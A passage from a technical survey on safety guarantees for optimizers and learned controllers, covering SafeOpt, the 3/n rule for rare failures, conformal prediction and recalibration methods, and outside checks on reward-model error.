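L may be easier to know than the norm because it has a plain meaning. It is how sharply performance can change when someone adjusts a setting. In their summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners must judge case by case whether the assumption is reasonable. Nobody has a comparable way to turn engineering knowledge into a norm.

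However, measurements can establish only a lower limit on L, as with the norm. In the example above, if the true slope reaches 3 instead of 2, the value at the edge of the admitted region could be −0.25. Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO with the wrong kernel and length scale, but not with an L that was too small.

A single L must also be large enough for the steepest part of the range. A small change in a setting can make a controlled machine unstable and sharply reduce its performance. If L has to be 20 to allow for such a drop, the admitted distance in the example shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025, even where the function is nearly flat.

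### What a run of successes can establish

Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, robots, deep brain stimulators and a particle accelerator, and have reported successes with fixed multipliers. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from these reports and their own tests that the algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not enforce a hard safety limit.

Such successes say little about rare failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

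$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 3%, and it would take about 300,000 to show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

In simulation, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs in 10,000 on each function when it used the proved β and the true norm, which puts the unsafe rate for each function below 0.03%. The proof allowed a rate of 1%, so its bound was conservative in these tests.

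Published successes are far fewer. Suppose 20 groups each run SafeOpt once with β = 2, on functions like those in the simulation. The average failure rate is 3.95%, so there is a 45% chance that no group will see an unsafe trial. Even on the worst function, five runs would all be safe 19% of the time.

The rule also depends on future trials resembling past ones. A long clean record on one quadrotor is weak evidence about another machine, because the risk varied so much from function to function. Trials within a run are not independent either, since one bad band can affect many of them. And if developers choose β by trial and error until the failures stop, the record omits the relevant failures, which happened during tuning. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a hard safety limit rules out such a tuning phase.

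### Tests on a motor and a patient

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested several safe methods in simulation and on an electric motor. None of the safe methods crossed a safety threshold in 55,000 simulated trials per method, while an optimizer that ignored safety did so in nearly a third of its trials. By the 3/n rule, each safe method's violation rate on these test functions was below about 0.006%.

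On the motor, each method had five runs of 100 trials to tune six controller settings. Three of the methods monitored performance, steady-state error and the energy of the control signal. Wang and colleagues' method had 39 threshold violations, and two variants of earlier safe methods had 39 and 61. One trial could violate all three thresholds, so 39 violations mean that at least 13 of the 500 trials, or 2.6%, violated a threshold. That is more than 400 times the limit from the simulation, but the limit applied only to the simulated functions, and the motor added disturbances from its sensors, temperature and load.

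Most of these violations were mild, such as a slow response or an overshoot, and noise may have caused some of them. None broke the hard limit on signal energy that protected the motor. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 0.6% after 500 trials without one. The violations occurred mainly while the methods were testing points near the edge of the safe set, where SafeOpt's proof depends most on a valid bound. Conformal methods for safe optimization use observed violations to correct the bound, but Wang and colleagues recommend physical interlocks and emergency shutdowns for safety-critical machines.

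In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) adjusted spinal stimulation for a paraplegic patient, the kind of problem that motivated SafeOpt. They ran 504 trials over a month and improved control of seven of the eight target muscles. Three settings counted as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury. For this patient and this range of settings, the rate of unsafe settings was below about 1.5% and the rate of injury below 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

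The method is optimistic, so this record is not evidence for pessimism. It admits a setting if the upper confidence bound on its safety exceeds the threshold, even when the setting is more likely unsafe than safe under the model. Much of the safety probably came from clinical knowledge, which supplied 132 starting configurations and restricted the settings the method could try. Wei and colleagues warn that the method may make more unsafe choices on a problem without such restrictions.

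### Deep reinforcement learning

Vignola and colleagues tested the effect of pessimism more directly with their remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The pessimistic version of their method applied the limit on collision cost to each of five neural networks' predictions, while the comparison version applied it only to the average prediction. Both started from the same model, trained on 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving. The pessimistic version improved on the original policy and kept its cost within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The comparison version had higher costs during training.

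The two versions differed only in how they used the five predictions, so this is good evidence that disagreement among the networks carried useful information about safety. In simulation, pessimism also kept costs within their limits on five tasks, with 25 runs of each. An otherwise similar method without pessimism exceeded the limits on some of the tasks.

The evidence about rare failures is weaker because the car drove only 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. Even if all 225 episodes were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.3%.

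Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a safety constraint together with the policy. The constraint is a barrier function, which gives every state a non-negative number. This number is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

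$$\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}.$$

With η = 0.05, ν = 1, c = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the limit is 15%. But c depends on a learned model of what happens next, and small errors in it add up over the steps. If the true c is 0.0005, the limit rises to 55%. Majumdar and colleagues add an error margin to c, which is valid only if the system's true behaviour belongs to the kernel's space. When the system predicts a violation, it replaces the planned action with the nearest one that a local linear model predicts to be safe. This correction makes no allowance for error in the linear prediction.

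In seven simulated tasks, the method guaranteed safety probabilities between 57.2% and 97.2%. It committed 24 violations while learning to balance an inverted pendulum and 105,113 while teaching a four-legged robot to walk. These numbers would be unacceptable on a real robot, although the method deliberately permits some violations. Majumdar and colleagues do not report training violations for the comparison methods, so it is unclear how many the barrier prevented.

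The finished policies did better, with an average safety cost of zero on five of the seven tasks. All the reported average costs are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each policy had only five test episodes. Five episodes without a violation are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

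## Proofs and tests of recalibration with new data

In many of the failures described so far, a system's stated uncertainty was too small, and nobody had compared it with outcomes in the regions the optimizer reached. The obvious remedy is to collect those outcomes and widen the error bars until they match the observed errors. Whether this works depends on where the new data come from and whether the optimizer then moves to other regions.

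### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires no assumptions about the model whose errors it measures, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains, whereas SafeOpt's proof requires a known norm. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration data that played no part in training. Suppose a reward model scores ten answers that people then grade. The overestimates (score minus grade), in order, are −0.20, −0.12, −0.08, −0.03, 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.30. A lower bound that holds at least 80% of the time takes four steps:

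1. Add one to the number of calibration points and multiply by the target: 11 × 0.8 = 8.8.
2. Round up to 9.
3. Take the ninth-smallest overestimate, 0.14.
4. Subtract it from each new score. An answer that scores 0.85 gets a lower bound of 0.71.

The proof assumes that the ten old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new overestimate is therefore equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so it has a 9/11, or 82%, chance of being among the lowest nine. A 90% bound uses the largest old overestimate, 0.30. A 95% bound would need the eleventh-lowest old overestimate, but there are only ten, so the only valid lower bound is minus infinity. A finite 95% bound requires at least 19 calibration points.

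The 82% is an average over new answers and over possible sets of ten calibration points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that guaranteeing coverage separately at each input is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions.

An optimizer breaks exchangeability. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good answers, and each answer's bound holds with probability 90%, independently of the others. The winner is the most overestimated answer, so its bound holds only if all 20 do, which happens 12% of the time. The method subtracts the same amount from every score, so it doesn't change which answer wins. Dividing the overestimates by an uncertainty estimate before ranking them would let that amount vary between answers, but the guarantee would still hold only on average.

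### Reweighting old data

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to inputs that an optimizer chooses. In its main example, an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose better ones. The proposals depend on the training data, but the relation between a protein and its properties stays the same.

Their method weights each old case by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the two largest overestimates in the ten-point example came from long answers, and the new policy writes long answers 80% of the time, up from 20% under the old policy, with no other change. Long answers then get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and short ones get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The new answer also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown overestimate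 as infinite.

For a new long answer, the weights add up to 14, and the ten known overestimates account for 10 of that, or 71%. This is less than 80%, so no finite bound can guarantee 80% coverage; the data contain too few long answers. For a new short answer, the 80% bound subtracts 0.30. The error bars widen where data are scarce, as pessimism requires, even if the model does not detect that an input is unfamiliar.

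The designer has to know the likelihood ratios, and the new distribution must not produce anything the old one never would. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that protein engineers often know both distributions because they choose how to generate the sequences. Language models also supply probabilities for their own answers. But if an optimizer always picks the highest-scoring answer, every other answer has zero probability, so calibration data on those answers get no weight and the bound is infinite. The method suits an optimizer that chooses at random, such as a quantilizer.

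A cruder correction needs only a limit on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) adds this limit to the target coverage. If the distance is at most 0.05, calibrating at 95% ensures 90% coverage, but if it could be 0.1 or more, no finite bound guarantees 90% coverage. Optimizing a policy can easily shift the distribution that much.

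*C-GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models, relies on a similar inequality. In tests, coverage stayed well above the guaranteed minimum when the questions changed from school mathematics to much harder science. Exceeding that minimum is a weak test, because the minimum falls as the shift grows. The shift also came from changing the questions rather than from optimization.

### Using the calibration data to choose a policy

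Reweighting can estimate the risk of one policy fixed in advance, but deploying the most ambitious of many policies that look safe brings back the optimizer's curse. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build this choice into the calibration. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose average harm is at most α, and an optimized policy π. They then define a family of policies between the two:

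$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a)\ \propto\ \min\{\pi(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\}.$$

A small β gives the safe policy and a large one gives the optimized policy. The method chooses β as follows:

1. Start with the smallest β.
2. Estimate the harm at that β by reweighting the recorded outcomes of earlier policies.
3. Add one imaginary record with the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight.
4. Raise β until the total exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.

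Like a quantilizer, the resulting policy limits how much likelier any action can become, but here the data set the limit. If harm lies between 0 and B, the expected harm is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced by another. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145.

Because of the imaginary record, ruling out rare harms takes many real records. Suppose n records from the safe policy contain no harm, and the new policy makes some actions c times as likely. The weights of the real records add up to about n, so the imaginary record alone contributes about c/(n + c). With 200 records and α = 0.1, c cannot exceed about 22. Allowing c = 10 with α = 0.0001 would take about 100,000 records.

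The safe policy can be a learned imitation, provided the records show what the imitation itself does. Using such records avoids the problem of an imitation that behaves differently from the people it copies. But the theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most α, that future situations resemble past ones, and that the weights are exact, though Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

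In experiments, the method kept failures at or below the chosen rate. On a Bayesian optimization task with a target of 40%, a standard method's violation rate exceeded the target at all three settings tested. Adding the cap kept violations below the target, with comparable or better rewards. Another set of tests used a target of 20%. These results support the calculation, but at failure rates far higher than anyone would accept for serious harm.

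### Holding the failure rate at a target

Online conformal prediction adjusts the error bars after each outcome and needs no likelihood ratios. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use it to replace SafeOpt's fixed multiplier β. They keep a running total Δ of excess failures:

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-a),$$

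where errₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the size of the adjustment and a is slightly below the target failure rate. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite and the system may try only its known safe starting inputs. If Δ is zero or less, β is zero, so the system trusts its predictions with no safety margin. In between, β is the multiplier that would give an interval with probability Δ under the Gaussian process.

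For example, with 50 trials, a target of 30%, η = 2 and Δ starting at zero, a is 0.276. An unsafe trial raises Δ by 1.45 and a safe one lowers it by 0.55. After one unsafe trial, the next must be a starting input. If the trials then remain safe, β falls to 1.6, then 0.45, then zero.

Because no failure can happen while Δ is at least 1, Δ can never exceed 1 + η(1 − a). This limits failures, here to 15 in 50 trials, whatever the unknown function is. The proof assumes that the starting inputs are safe and that it is clear immediately after each trial whether the trial was safe. A version for noisy measurements counts a trial as unsafe unless its measured value clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, normal noise and 90% confidence, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

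Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with the correct kernel and with one whose length scale was three times too long, which is more dangerous than one that is too short. The table shows averages over 1,000 experiments of 20 noiseless trials each. The target failure rate was 10%, although SafeOpt aims for no failures.

| Kernel | Method | Unsafe trials | Best value found, relative to the optimum |
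|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a large enough norm bound | SafeOpt | None | About 83% |
| Correct | Online conformal | Below 10% | 84.5% |
| Wrong | SafeOpt | Above 10% | Higher than online conformal |
| Wrong | Online conformal | Below 10% | About 87.5% |

With the correct kernel, the online method scored 1.5 percentage points higher than SafeOpt but tried some unsafe inputs, while SafeOpt tried none. With the wrong kernel, it stayed within its target failure rate and tried fewer unsafe inputs than SafeOpt, but the best input it found was somewhat worse. In a longer test with the wrong kernel, 50 trials and a target failure rate of 30%, the online method was safer than SafeOpt and also found a better input. It reached 97.5% of the optimum, against 94.5% for SafeOpt, whose failure rate was above 30% for much of the run.

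The main drawback is that the method permits failures. Its proof needs a ≥ 0, which requires the target rate times the number of trials to exceed one, so the method always allows at least one unsafe trial. It also counts a slight overshoot and a fatal dose as one failure each, and it restores the average by making later trials safer. That is reasonable for film recommendations, another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, where a failure was a film the user rated below four out of five, but not when the first failure could kill a patient and leave no later trials.

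Many other online methods guarantee even less. Prinster and colleagues note that these methods limit only the average over an indefinitely long run. Where one failure is catastrophic, an imitator that asks for help before it acts is a better fit, and so is the Lipschitz-only method if its constants are right.

### Recalibrating after each policy update

A system can also recalibrate between policies, using data from the latest one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that must avoid a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes near. The car plans to stay outside a region around the pedestrian's predicted path. After each plan, the researchers measured the prediction errors in 1,000 simulated runs and recalculated the region's radius so that it would contain the pedestrian's actual path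 90% of the time.

When the car simply adopted the new radius, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds. At first the car stayed far from the pedestrian, so the pedestrian hardly reacted and the measured errors were small. The smaller radius let the car drive closer, and the pedestrian then moved in ways the calibration data did not contain. Coverage recovered only once the radius stopped changing.

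The researchers' remedy is to add a margin for the next policy change. Let r be the current radius, q the radius that the new data support and κ a limit on how strongly a change in radius can alter the prediction errors. If q is no larger than r, the next radius is

$$r_{\text{next}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

In a second simulation, with small drones, the radius started at 8 metres, the first data supported 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore 3.82 metres, and it shrank to about 1 metre within five rounds. With this margin, coverage stayed at or above 90% in both simulations.

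The guarantee requires a safe starting radius and a valid κ, which depends on how sharply pedestrians or other drones can react. A designer may not know this any better than they know the norm in SafeOpt. The paper's proof that the radius converges covers only κ below one third, so it does not cover the drone result. Every method in the drone tests avoided collisions in all runs, which shows that simple recalibration can be enough when policy changes have little effect on others.

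*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same kind of margin to feedback controllers. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to groups of agents, where changing the safety margins can invalidate the calibration.

### Outside checks on reward models

For a reward model, the outcomes must come from fresh human grades or an exact checker, because an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab call such an outside measure an anchor. Let z be the error of the ensemble's mean score, with variance v. Subtracting an anchor from the mean score leaves z − η, where η is the anchor's own error. If η has variance τ² and is independent of z, the variance of this difference is v + τ². A second anchor whose errors are independent of both removes the excess:

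$$\operatorname{Cov}(z-\eta_1,\ z-\eta_2)=v.$$

Suppose the true error variance v is 0.04 and each anchor's errors have variance 0.09. With one anchor, the estimated error variance is 0.13, more than three times the true value, while the covariance from two anchors gives the correct 0.04. In practice, Afrin and Shihab compare two answers to the same prompt, which cancels any constant offset for that prompt. In simulations with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from two anchors was within 0.002 of that value at every noise level. One anchor is enough if it is an exact checker, because an exact checker has no noise.

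The anchors' independence matters more than their precision. If the reward models and both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount, that error cancels out of both differences and doesn't affect the covariance. Two human raters with the same bias would therefore give false reassurance. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model.

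They also turned the variance estimate into a guaranteed limit on how much a search can overstate quality. On school mathematics, with 80 pairs of answers, the median variance estimate was 0.017 but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the variance estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The limit also assumes that the searched answers come from the same distribution as the graded ones, so a newly trained policy needs new grades.

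### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Developers can instead grade the optimized policy's answers, add the grades to the training data and optimize again. This targets the errors the optimizer has found, but the retrained system may find new ones. Prinster and colleagues ran such a loop with a 14-million-parameter language model that proposed sequences in a synthetic protein design task. In each round, they evaluated the model's proposals with an exact checker and used the results to retrain the model. Without their cap on the policy, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the design rules. With the cap, the failure rate followed the chosen target, and target failure rates above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

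The policy was a tiny model, and the loop retrained it directly, without a learned reward model, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about chatbots. But even exact labels on the policy's own outputs did not keep the next policy safe. The car simulation failed for a similar reason, since each new plan relied on data collected under the previous one.

A developer can remove that gap by ending training before the last round of grading. The final policy then does not depend on the new grades, and a random sample of its answers is exchangeable with future answers to similar prompts. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 answers without a serious failure put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A developer who tests ten policies and deploys one that passes should apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the upper limit to about 0.18%. If the developer uses the grades for more training, the result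 no longer applies to the deployed policy.
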